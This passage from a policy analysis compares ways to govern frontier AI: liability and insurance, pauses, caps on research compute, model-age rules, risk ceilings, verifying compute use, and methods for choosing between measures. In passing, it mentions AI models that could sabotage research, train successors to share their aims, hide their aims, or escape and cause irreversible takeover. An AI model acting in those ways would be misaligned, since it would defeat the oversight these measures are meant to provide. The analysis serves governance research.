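Even under strict liability, a developer can have too little financial reason to take precautions if a disaster would bankrupt it. For example, a hypothetical developer has $20 billion of assets and a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than its assets, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected loss by only $10 million, so the developer wouldn't take it.

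The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an accident showed that a developer had risked a larger disaster that could not be compensated, courts would add punitive damages for that risk to the compensation for the victim's loss. Plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove malice or recklessness.

In the example, the part of the expected harm that the developer could never pay is 0.1% of $980 billion, or $980 million. Suppose the same model has a 20% chance of causing a warning accident that does $100 million of damage. To recover $980 million on average, a court would have to add

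$980 million / 0.2 = $4.9 billion

in punitive damages to each warning accident. The developer can afford that, so it now has a reason to pay for the $100 million precaution. Halving the risk of disaster would also halve the punitive damages, as long as the court could tell that the risk had fallen.

The remedy depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. If the chance of a warning accident were 2%, the punitive damages would have to be $49 billion, more than twice the developer's assets. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage might never cause a warning accident. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts can't agree on that probability.

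American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In the example, they would be 49 times the compensation. A legislature could expressly authorise such punitive damages, and a court might count the disaster that could have happened as well as the actual damage, but nobody can be sure the award would survive a constitutional challenge.

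Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, though Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. Embedded evaluators could supply that information. But insurers have little history from which to price AI disasters, and one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

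US nuclear power has dealt with a similar problem since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators share the excess, up to a limit. AI developers could share costs the same way, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. A limit would still leave the largest disasters uncovered, so insurance should not replace safety rules.

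### Should compliance shield a firm?

Developers would like a law that protects them from lawsuits if they follow the safety rules. Such a shield makes their costs easier to predict, and it could persuade them to accept audits. But safety rules quickly go out of date, and developers usually know more than the people who wrote them. Suppose a company meets every requirement but knows that another $10 million of monitoring would prevent $40 million of expected harm. With a full shield, it has no financial reason to spend the money.

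American courts traditionally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. That is a good rule for frontier AI too, because it rewards developers that comply while still letting a victim show that the company ignored a danger it knew about. Lawmakers sometimes compromise by shielding compliant companies only from punitive damages. This would be a mistake in Weil's scheme, which relies on punitive damages to cover the risk of catastrophe.

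Liability works well against ordinary harms but too poorly against catastrophes to be the main protection against them. It is extremely well targeted because it needs no compute threshold, applies to internal use and makes only developers whose models do harm pay damages. It slows diffusion somewhat if developers raise prices or withdraw from risky uses such as medicine. If the danger never appears, developers pay no damages, although they will still have paid lawyers and insurers.

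Liability is fair to careful developers that have similar assets to their rivals, because they will cause fewer accidents. It is less fair when a reckless startup has only $200 million to lose. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but would also make it harder for a small, careful company to compete with one that can afford the premiums. Judges and juries decide liability cases, so officials can't easily misuse them, but rich opponents can harass a developer with lawsuits.

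### The four measures compared

The grades are for sensibly drafted versions of each measure: disclosure rules with minimum standards, compulsory audits that cover internal use, approval requirements limited to a few catastrophic risks, and strict liability for what models do on their own.

| Test | Disclosure | Auditing | Approval at release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Modest: reveals danger without removing it | Moderate: better with embedded evaluators | Good for released models, poor for internal use | Good for ordinary harm, poor for catastrophe |
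| Targeting | Good | Good | Good, if tests are accurate | Very good |
| Diffusion | Very good | Good, if releases don't wait | Poor | Fair |
| Cost if the risk is small | Very good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Fairness to cautious actors | Fair | Good | Good, with common tests | Fair: firms with few assets risk less |
| Resistance to misuse | Good | Fair | Poor without strong safeguards | Good |
| Concentration of power | Fair | Good: outsiders see internal models | Poor: widens the internal lead | Fair: insurance burdens small firms |

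## Applying the tests to direct limits on AI research

A developer can obey every disclosure, auditing, approval and liability rule and still improve its models as fast as it likes. Direct limits restrict the research itself by limiting the computing power it uses, the AI systems that may assist it, or the risk it may create. The AI Futures Project set out four designs in August 2026. It would start with a temporary pause, then impose either minimum shares of computing power or a rule on the age of the models that assist research, and finally set a ceiling on assessed risk. The main alternatives are Calero's cap and tax, and the speed limit in Amodei's November essay.

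### A temporary pause

During a pause, a developer is not allowed to make its best models more capable, including those it uses only internally. The AI Futures Project would enforce this by making each company use all its computing power for external inference and leave idle any chips that customers don't need. Auditors would look for training runs and experiments without having to judge their purpose. The project therefore thinks the United States could impose a pause with almost no preparation.

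Developers would still make some progress during a pause. They could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A strict pause would also hold back safety research by stopping the experiments it needs. An exemption would protect that work, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable.

The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was much looser and asked for six months without training any model more capable than GPT-4. Such a pause risks an overhang, and Calero also objects in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pausing too early stops people from learning where the dangerous level lies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder.

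On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a legislative package that includes a temporary halt to self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A pause is defensible as a stopgap if the danger looks close and officials are preparing something better. It is a poor long-term measure because a developer can't earn permission to resume by becoming safer.

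### Minimum shares of computing power

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for capability research and 40 for customers. The AI Futures Project's example would require at least 70% for external inference and 25% for published safety research. The developer would have to move 30 units to customers and 25 to safety research, leaving 5 for capability research, a cut of 92%.

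Progress would fall by less than 92%, because researchers would keep their most promising experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

With the same labour and a twelfth of the computing power, progress would continue at (1/12)^0.45, or about 33% of its old speed.

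Safety research can also make models more capable. A better way to find a model's mistakes, for example, can help a developer train a stronger one. The more this happens, the less the rule slows progress:

| Share of safety computing that also advances capability | Effective capability research | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 units | 33% |
| One-fifth | 10 units | 45% |
| Half | 17.5 units | 57% |
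| All | 30 units | 73% |

The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover of one-fifth. The speeds in the table are probably too high, because AI agents do some of the research labour and run on the same chips. The exponents are also rough estimates, and nobody has tested the formula on a cut this deep.

Publication is meant to keep the spillover small, because a company would have to share any capability gains with its competitors. But some competitors are abroad, so publishing those gains could shorten the American lead. Strict publication rules might also lead researchers to avoid the company's best code, which would make their work less relevant to real models. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it only if the research proved useful for safety without advancing capability too much.

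The extra computing for safety research could instead come from what is now used to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how late any new capability may arrive. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better.

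This suggests that a government could get much of the benefit of a safety minimum without cutting research so deeply. However, Gan's limit on delay rules out the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project wants, and customers would have less AI to use. Gan also found that a government loses little by committing to a rule before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

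A percentage limit weakens as a company grows. If the developer doubled its total computing power every year, its 5% would be back to 60 units in just over three and a half years. One remedy is to set the limit as a fixed amount. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, among other options, limiting research to 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

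### Limits on which models may help with research

Under the AI Futures Project's model-age rule, only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. People could still do research with any number of chips. The rule would also delay when an AI system becomes capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

The rule slows research more as AI becomes more useful for it. Suppose the newest model makes researchers 20% more productive, and a nine-month-old model makes them 15% more productive. Using the older model would reduce their output by only about 4%. If AI research accelerated until the newest model made them five times as productive and the older one twice as productive, the rule would reduce their output by 60%. People who doubt that AI research will speed up therefore have less reason to oppose the rule,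 since they should expect it to have little effect.

Amodei's speed limit works the same way but imposes a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei explains that companies have used AI for years for routine tasks such as writing data-filtering code. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

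Gould and Bostock quote his description of the wait as a "control rod", like those that slow a nuclear reactor, though they estimate that it would gain only a few months. The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might release improvements to its researchers in many steps, each too small to trigger it. The law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the best one that has already completed its wait.

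Both rules require auditors to decide what counts as AI research. For example, asking a new model to fix the payroll system is not AI research, but asking it to fix the training code is. Testing and safety research should be exempt, though the AI Futures Project would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The choice between limiting models and limiting computing power depends partly on what is speeding up research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately puts AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, a model-age rule would leave much of the acceleration untouched. A computing limit would affect both causes, because AI assistants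 also need chips.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), forecasters rate compute caps as equal to or slightly better than model-age rules, and think combining the two would be best. The cap would slow research immediately, while the model-age rule would have more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

### California's combined bill

Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announces SB 27, a bill that would both limit the percentage of computing power a developer could use for research and impose a wait for new models. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.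 The drafters have left the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace in other ways or set a minimum for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill because of the urgency, but says that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have deterred him. That risk remains, since the office would have wide discretion over some of the world's most valuable companies.

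Lifland and colleagues also support the bill but point out several weaknesses. Both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below this threshold could be better than the older, larger models that the wait would allow, so a developer could comply while hardly slowing down. Startups could also use a large developer's newest models for AI research, and the results might reach that developer.

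Independent verification of the developers' computing reports would also start late, on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. Each developer would choose how to measure its own computing power, which would favour companies with a wide mix of chips. Federal action may also block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals.

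### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth design limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period will cause an irreversible disaster. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

The project derived this figure from its own rough forecasts. It supposes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That comes to roughly 1% per company per month when spread over the months of development and three frontier companies.

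A ceiling of 1% risk per company per month adds up quickly. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 30% in a year and 40% after 17 months. The project itself calls the ceiling "enormously high", and notes that US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The total risk also grows with the number of companies, reaching about 51% in a year if six companies were at the ceiling. A fixed national total would avoid this, but officials would have to divide it among companies, and a newcomer might get nothing.

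A risk ceiling rewards safety in ways that a computing limit can't. Suppose a company could use a training method that needs ten times as much computing power but is much easier for people to monitor. The method would use up the company's allowance under a computing limit, but it could let the company keep working under a risk ceiling. The risk ceiling would also give the company a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model at once.

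However, nobody can measure the risk well enough yet. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is about 1.9%, so the company would have to stop because of the third assessor's estimate. If the third assessor had said 1%, the average would be about 0.5% and the company could continue. An official who wanted to help or hurt the company would only have to influence one assessor.

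Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project in November, argues against relying on "safety cases", in which a developer must convince auditors that a model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, and auditors will face strong pressure to approve it anyway. The public might then see official approval of work that is as risky as before. Judging each model separately also ignores the danger that someone steals the company's methods, and may slow research too late. In August, the project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, so Westover's objections are mainly a reason to develop risk assessment before using it to set the pace of research.

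Lifland reports that Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security than in capping the computing power used for research. That would be a reasonable rule for a specific danger with a good test, such as help with biological weapons. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because a model may hide its aims.

### Calero's cap and rising tax

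Calero proposes combining three limits. A hard cap would limit how much computing power a company could use for research in a year. Below that cap, a tax would rise with each additional block of research computing, starting at a threshold high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

For example, suppose a unit of computing power costs $100 million a year. The first 10 units are untaxed, the next 20 carry a 50% tax and the next 20 a 200% tax, with a cap at 50 units. If using another unit for research is worth $200 million a year to the developer, the developer will pay $150 million for each unit in the second block but not $300 million in the third, so it will stop at 30. If a discovery doubles that value to $400 million, the developer will use 50 units and pay $5 billion a year in tax, but the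 cap will prevent it from using more.

The government could raise a company's cap after approving its safety plan. This would encourage safety research, but it would also bring back some of the judgement that makes risk ceilings easy to abuse. A common cap also lets smaller companies catch up, so more companies would be close to the dangerous level.

### When a tax beats a cap

A cap fixes the amount of research but leaves its cost to companies uncertain, while a tax fixes the price but leaves the amount uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that whether it is worse to set the cap or the tax at the wrong level depends on how quickly the value of another unit of research falls as a company does more (c) and how quickly the harm from another unit rises (h).

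Suppose a regulator thinks 20 units of research are best for society and can either cap research at 20 or set a tax it expects to have the same effect. Each unit turns out to be worth $20 million more to the developer than the regulator thought. If c is $2 million, the developer will do 10 more units under the tax than the regulator planned.

| | Harm rises slowly (h = $0.5 million) | Harm rises steeply (h = $8 million) |
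|---|---|---|
| Best amount in hindsight | 28 units | 22 units |
| Society's loss from the cap (20 units) | $80 million | $20 million |
| Society's loss from the tax (30 units) | $5 million | $320 million |

On average, the tax's advantage over the cap is

σ² × (c − h) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of research. The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. Calero reaches a similar conclusion: caps suit catastrophes that happen suddenly at some level of capability, while taxes suit harms that grow gradually, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to.

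Two features of AI research strengthen the case for a cap. First, in a close race, another unit of research may be worth nearly as much as the one before, because a small lead can win the market. That makes c small, so a tax set slightly too low would allow far too much research. Second, a breakthrough can make research both more valuable and more dangerous, and under a tax companies would then do more of it.

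However, Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator sets the limit once. A tax does better if officials can correct it every month. A cap also helps only if it is set at roughly the right level, and nobody knows where the harm starts to rise steeply. Calero's combination of a tax and a cap is a sensible response to that uncertainty, because the tax discourages research before it reaches the cap.

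Companies could trade shares of a common cap on computing, as they trade permits to emit carbon. Calero considers this a poor fit because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while a unit of computing does more harm in a frontier laboratory than in a startup.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all limits on research require reliable reports of how companies use their computing power. Even a model-age rule needs them, because a developer could otherwise run a new model on chips that nobody monitors.

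*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such reports could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it ran and what data it used. People and AI systems would then classify each job by whether it advances capability. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's invented example, capability research takes 64% of the computing power and customers get 19%.

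Dean and Larsen think this basic method would fail under the pressure of a real slowdown, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error is larger than the research allowance under the 70/25 rule. A company with 100 units of computing power could use 11 for capability research while reporting 5. The same error would matter much less under a 20% cap, where the company could use 26 units instead of 20. A government should therefore not set a limit tighter than its auditors can check.

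Four technical methods could make the reports more reliable:

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering data centres | Devices measure power use or network traffic to infer the type of work | Power meters are ordinary equipment; traffic monitors need development |
| Chip-based checks | A protected part of the chip signs a record of the program it ran | Some commercial chips can do this, but an owner may be able to tamper with them |
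| Re-running samples | Auditors repeat randomly chosen jobs and compare the results | Feasible with a cooperative company; little tested at frontier scale |
| Inspection by AI | An AI system reads confidential logs and reports only its findings | Useful now as help for human auditors, but unproven alone |

Metering works best for large training runs, where thousands of chips exchange data constantly. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, because a model generating practice answers looks much like one serving customers.

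Chip-based checks can show that a company ran the program it reported. The AI Futures Project thinks these checks would be hard to defeat without physical tampering, which it considers unlikely in a company's own data centres. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. They could add further assurance, but they are still too slow for routine use on the largest models.

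Auditors can catch false records by re-running a small random sample of jobs. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record if the developer misreported 5% of its jobs, but only a 45% chance if it misreported 1%. Auditors can't sample a job that the developer never logged, so they also need to count the chips and check that the logs account for all of them. Even an exact rerun doesn't show whether a job was safety research or capability research.

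An AI inspector could read far more records than a human team. Auditors could erase its memory afterwards, so it would be less likely than a person to leak secrets to a competitor. But it might misclassify ambiguous work, and a developer's own model would be a poor choice for inspecting the research that produced it. Human auditors should check a random selection of its decisions.

A national government can start without most of this technology. It can put auditors inside companies, interview employees, protect whistleblowers and punish false reports severely. Companies already track their computing closely because it is expensive. Auditors can subtract customers' use from a company's total computing power and compare the remainder with the research the company reports. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough for domestic rules.

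An international limit needs more verification than a domestic one, because a state can tamper with chips, interfere with their supply or protect companies that cheat. It may also have secret data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or in the near future. That is plausible for data centres that a country declares and opens to inspectors, but not for hidden ones. Many of the necessary tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

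The AI Futures Project says that countries that wanted an immediate international pause might have to switch off most of their AI chips if they hadn't prepared for one. If they had equipment that limited the chips to serving customers, they could keep most of the benefits of existing AI. Governments that may want an agreement later should therefore fund verification technology now.

### Is it too early?

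The Institute for Progress warns against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. Its version of pacing requires a threshold that nobody has agreed on, and experts still dispute how much AI is speeding up its own development. Leicht adds that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. Calero acknowledges that officials with the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would be better, which is a further argument for waiting.

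These are good reasons not to impose a pause or a 5% research limit today, since both would be a heavy burden from the first day. They are weaker against a model-age rule, which imposes little burden unless AI greatly speeds up research. They also don't justify delaying reports on computing, which officials would need before they could enforce most limits. Leicht himself wants people to work out the mechanisms now, because policymakers may otherwise choose a bad one in a hurry.

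Legislatures may not have much time to decide on limits. Lifland and colleagues report that one forecaster at the AI Futures Project has a median estimate of May 2027 for when AI will fully automate AI research, and that the others expect it later that year. These forecasters already favour limits, and their forecasts may be wrong. But if they are right, a legislature that waits for experts to agree will act too late.

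### Or too weak?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car should stop, and that Amodei's plan amounts to slowing to 85. Häggström was reacting mainly to Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. If six more generations of models separated us from a dangerous one, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. 90-day waits would add at most a year and a half, although research with older models would continue throughout.

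Supporters of stronger limits also doubt that these limits would be enough. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration they fear by about a year. They think the cap would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. Even the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would allow a 40% chance of disaster.

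A stricter national law wouldn't fully answer this criticism. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain many years. A domestic limit is therefore most valuable if the government uses the time to negotiate such an agreement and the country keeps enough of a lead to do so.

### How the designs compare

The size of the cap greatly affects that lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States appears able to slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and both use 60% for capability research, then China uses 0.6 units and the United States uses 5.4. Capping the American share at 15% would reduce its figure to 1.35, still more than twice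 China's. A 5% cap would reduce it to 0.45, less than China's. China might also pool its computing power, while American companies would probably continue to divide theirs.

The form of the limit matters more at home. Minimum shares favour companies that already have many customers, because a company with 1,000 units could use 50 for capability research while one with 100 could use only 5. A startup with no customers couldn't comply without an exemption. A common cap in units would let every company use the same amount. Model-age rules limit another advantage, because customers could use a new model for months before its developer could use it for research.

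The designs would also have very different effects if the danger never appeared. A pause would delay every new model with no safety benefit. A cap and tax would slow useful research too, but the government could spend the revenue or return it to taxpayers. A risk ceiling could do almost no harm if assessors recognised that the work was safe, but a great deal if they didn't.

The grades below assume national laws with embedded auditors. The speed limit is Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

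| Test | Pause | Minimum shares (70/25) | Nine-month model-age rule | Risk ceiling | Cap and tax | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Good while it lasts | Good, if spillover is small | Fair now, good if AI speeds up research | Poor until assessors can measure risk | Good | Modest: gains a few months |
| Targeting | Poor: stops safety research too | Fair: cuts harmless research as well | Good | Very good in theory | Fair: cuts harmless research as well | Good |
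| Diffusion | Good at first, then no better models arrive | Good: customers get more computing | Good | Fair: may discourage releases | Good | Very good |
| Cost if the risk is small | Very poor | Poor | Good | Uncertain | Fair: tax raises revenue | Good |
| Fairness to cautious actors | Good at home, poor abroad | Good at home, poor abroad at 5% | Good | Good if assessors are consistent | Good at home; abroad depends on the level | Good |
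| Resistance to misuse | Fair: officials choose when it ends | Good | Fair: auditors classify research | Poor | Good if rates and caps are uniform | Fair: an agency can lengthen it |
| Concentration of power | Poor: freezes the ranking | Poor: favours large companies | Good: public access comes first | Fair | Good: followers can catch up | Fair: too short to change much |

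## Choosing when the tests conflict

None of the measures compared so far does well on all seven tests, partly because some features that improve a measure on one test make it worse on another. Better drafting can reduce some of these conflicts. For the rest, an evaluator needs a method of choosing.

### Where the tests conflict

Precisely targeted measures are easier to misuse because someone has to judge which research is dangerous. A risk ceiling, for example, depends on assessors whom a hostile official could pressure. A common cap on research computing is harder to abuse, but it restricts safe research as well as dangerous research. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar problem with rules on how people use AI. A rule against only the harmful uses requires someone to monitor every use, which may require a central authority.

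A drafter can limit the damage by combining a fixed limit with narrow discretion. Suppose every developer may use 20 units of computing power for research, and assessors may raise this to 25 for a developer with unusually good safeguards but may never lower it. The worst a hostile official can do is deny a critic the extra 5 units. The rule will still stop some harmless research, because exempting it would require someone to decide what counts as harmless.

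Measures that cost little tend to have little effect, because they usually let companies carry on much as before. Spending on defences is the main exception, because it also protects people from ordinary hackers and diseases. A trigger eases this conflict by postponing the expensive part of a measure, but it leads to some false alarms and late starts.

Exempting small firms protects competition but lets them do risky work without the same oversight. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that if newcomers can enter a market easily, rules for established companies may just shift the activity to less scrupulous ones. Covering small developers and refunding part of their costs would solve most of this problem, but the regulator would need more staff. If a thorough inspection takes four inspectors, an agency with 40 can inspect 10 developers at once but not 50.

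Coordination between careful companies can look like a cartel because both delay new products. A limit set by the government avoids most of the antitrust problem, and prices help distinguish such a limit from a cartel. A cartel usually raises prices by restricting supply, whereas a research limit that shifts chips from research to serving customers increases the supply of existing AI. If prices rose after the limit took effect, officials should look for collusion, although growing demand could also be the cause. In either case, customers would wait longer for better models.

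Safeguards against abuse take time, but an escaped model could do great damage in hours. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, even though the classic AI catastrophes would require quick executive action. They note that in a real emergency, a government might want to take the steps that the Pentagon took or threatened against Anthropic.

An emergency order can hurt a company in the days before a judge reviews it, even if the order lapses without the judge's approval. The government should therefore reserve its fastest powers for less dangerous actions. An official who can order an immediate inspection has much less scope for abuse than one who can order an immediate shutdown.

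Good drafting can therefore resolve most of the conflict over small firms and cartels. It helps less with the other three conflicts, because recognising danger will always take judgement, strong restrictions will usually be expensive, and checking an official's decision will always take time.

### Ways of combining the scores

Suppose an evaluator scores two measures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on each of seven tests. Measure A scores 5 on six tests and 1 on resistance to misuse, for a total of 31. Measure B scores 4 on every test, for a total of 28.

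| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the scores | A wins, 31 to 28 |
| Add the scores, counting misuse three times | B wins, 36 to 33 |
| Disqualify any measure with a score below 2 | B wins |
| Eliminate any measure that is worse than another on every test | Both survive |
| Compare the lowest scores | B wins, 4 to 1 |

If misuse has a weight of w and every other test has a weight of 1, A scores 30 + w and B scores 24 + 4w. B scores higher if w is greater than 2. Someone who prefers A on the sum therefore assumes that misuse matters no more than twice as much as any other test.

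Adding up the scores lets good ones make up for bad ones, which is a mistake when failing one test makes the good scores worthless. The law that only requires developers to post a statement that they take safety seriously, for example, would score 5 on six tests and 1 on effectiveness. Its total of 31 would be higher than B's, although the law would achieve nothing.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, explains when scores on different criteria can be added together. The trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on how well the option does on a third. If people asked to compare two criteria answer "it depends", this condition may not hold. The seven tests often fail it. For example, how much diffusion is worth giving up for a fairer measure depends on whether the measure works.

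The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells analysts to weight each criterion by both its importance and its "swing", the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion. Safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but they can't use it to choose if every car on their list is equally safe. Similarly, someone who cares deeply about diffusion should give it little weight when comparing four measures that all barely affect it.

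Small changes in the weights can also change the winner. In a worked example from a UK government guide, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight on the second criterion rises from 50% to 60%, and two other weights fall, C wins by 83 to 82.5. A copying error can also reverse the result. The guide gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, and with the lower score A would win under both sets of weights.

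A minimum standard prevents a good total from hiding a serious failure, but it gives too much weight to small differences near the minimum. Suppose A's drafters add court review, which raises its misuse score from 1 to 2 and lowers its effectiveness score from 5 to 4. A still totals 31, but it now qualifies and ranks above B. That may be the right result if the court review is real. But if evaluators can't agree whether the misuse score is 1 or 2, that one point determines whether A or B is chosen. A better minimum standard is a fact that people can check, such as whether a court can suspend an order within 14 days.

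The safest method is to eliminate any measure that is worse than another on every test, because this doesn't require deciding how much weight each test should get. For example, a measure that scored 3 on every test would be eliminated because B is better on all of them. Elimination rarely leaves only one measure, since most serious proposals are better than their rivals on at least one test.

Comparing only the lowest scores gives them too much weight. If A's misuse score rose to 3, its total would be 33, yet B would still rank higher because its lowest score is 4. Looking for bad outcomes across possible futures makes more sense than looking for them across tests. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) recommends testing a strategy against many plausible futures instead of predicting which one will happen. Lempert and Popper, who developed the method at the research institute RAND,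 look for actions that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever future arrives. This is less extreme than planning for the worst future, which could justify almost any restriction.

A sensible way to choose between frontier AI measures is to set minimum standards for effectiveness and misuse, eliminate any measure that is worse than another on every test, and consider how the rest would perform in several possible futures. A measure's total score across the tests is useful only as a rough check. Similarly, British rules on public spending let officials use scored criteria to narrow a long list of options, but require them to analyse costs and benefits or cost-effectiveness when comparing shortlisted options.

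### A package can pass where its parts fail

Some conflicts disappear when one measure supplies what another lacks. A government could pass a single law with four parts:

1. From the first day, every frontier developer reports how it uses its computing power, reports serious incidents and admits embedded evaluators.
2. A trigger goes off if two of three independent testing bodies find that a developer's best internal models have improved by 21 points in six months on Epoch AI's scale. That is three times the average pace since late 2024.
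3. Within 14 days of the trigger, a common cap on research computing takes effect for every developer. It lapses after 90 days unless officials publish their reasons for keeping it and a court confirms that the trigger's conditions were met.
4. Every six months, officials review the trigger and the cap and can move either one up or down for everyone. The power to impose a cap expires after three years unless Congress renews it, but the reporting duties continue.

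The scores below are rough judgements, and the minimum standard is a score of 3 on every test.

| Test | Reports and evaluators alone | Common cap at once | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Targeting | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Diffusion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost if the risk is small | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fairness to cautious actors | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Resistance to misuse | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concentration of power | 4 | 4 | 4 |
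| Total | 25 | 24 | 24 |

Reports and evaluators have the highest total score but fail the effectiveness test because they find danger without stopping it. The cap fails the cost test because it restricts research even if the danger never appears. The package passes every test because the reports provide evidence for the trigger and make the cap enforceable, and the trigger avoids most of the restriction if research stays slow.

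The reports have to come first because the cap depends on them. The AI Futures Project would also pilot its proposals before the government needs them. Its first choice for a pilot is a requirement to devote 5% to 20% of computing power to safety research, because the publication rules for that research need working out in practice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that governments be able to act early, scale up their response and revise the rules quickly as conditions change.

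The package has weaknesses. The trigger could miss a dangerous advance that hardly affects test scores. The power to impose a cap could expire during a crisis, so Congress should have to vote on renewal at least six months before it expires. Legislators might also pass the reporting duties but drop the cap, which would leave a law that fails the effectiveness test.

A trigger can also make agreement easier. The Institute for Progress points out that people often disagree about pacing because they expect AI research to accelerate by different amounts, and that a concrete threshold might let them compromise. Someone who thinks research will never speed up enough to reach the threshold should expect the cap never to take effect.

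### How the choice depends on what people believe

The earlier example shows how much beliefs matter. The restriction costs $200 billion and cuts a possible $5 trillion loss by 30%. Its trigger goes off in 70% of dangerous futures and 10% of harmless ones. The table shows the average gain or loss for four readers with different beliefs. The fourth also thinks any power to restrict research has a 10% chance of leading to an abuse that costs the country $1 trillion.

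| Reader | Chance of catastrophe | Restrict now | Restrict on a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
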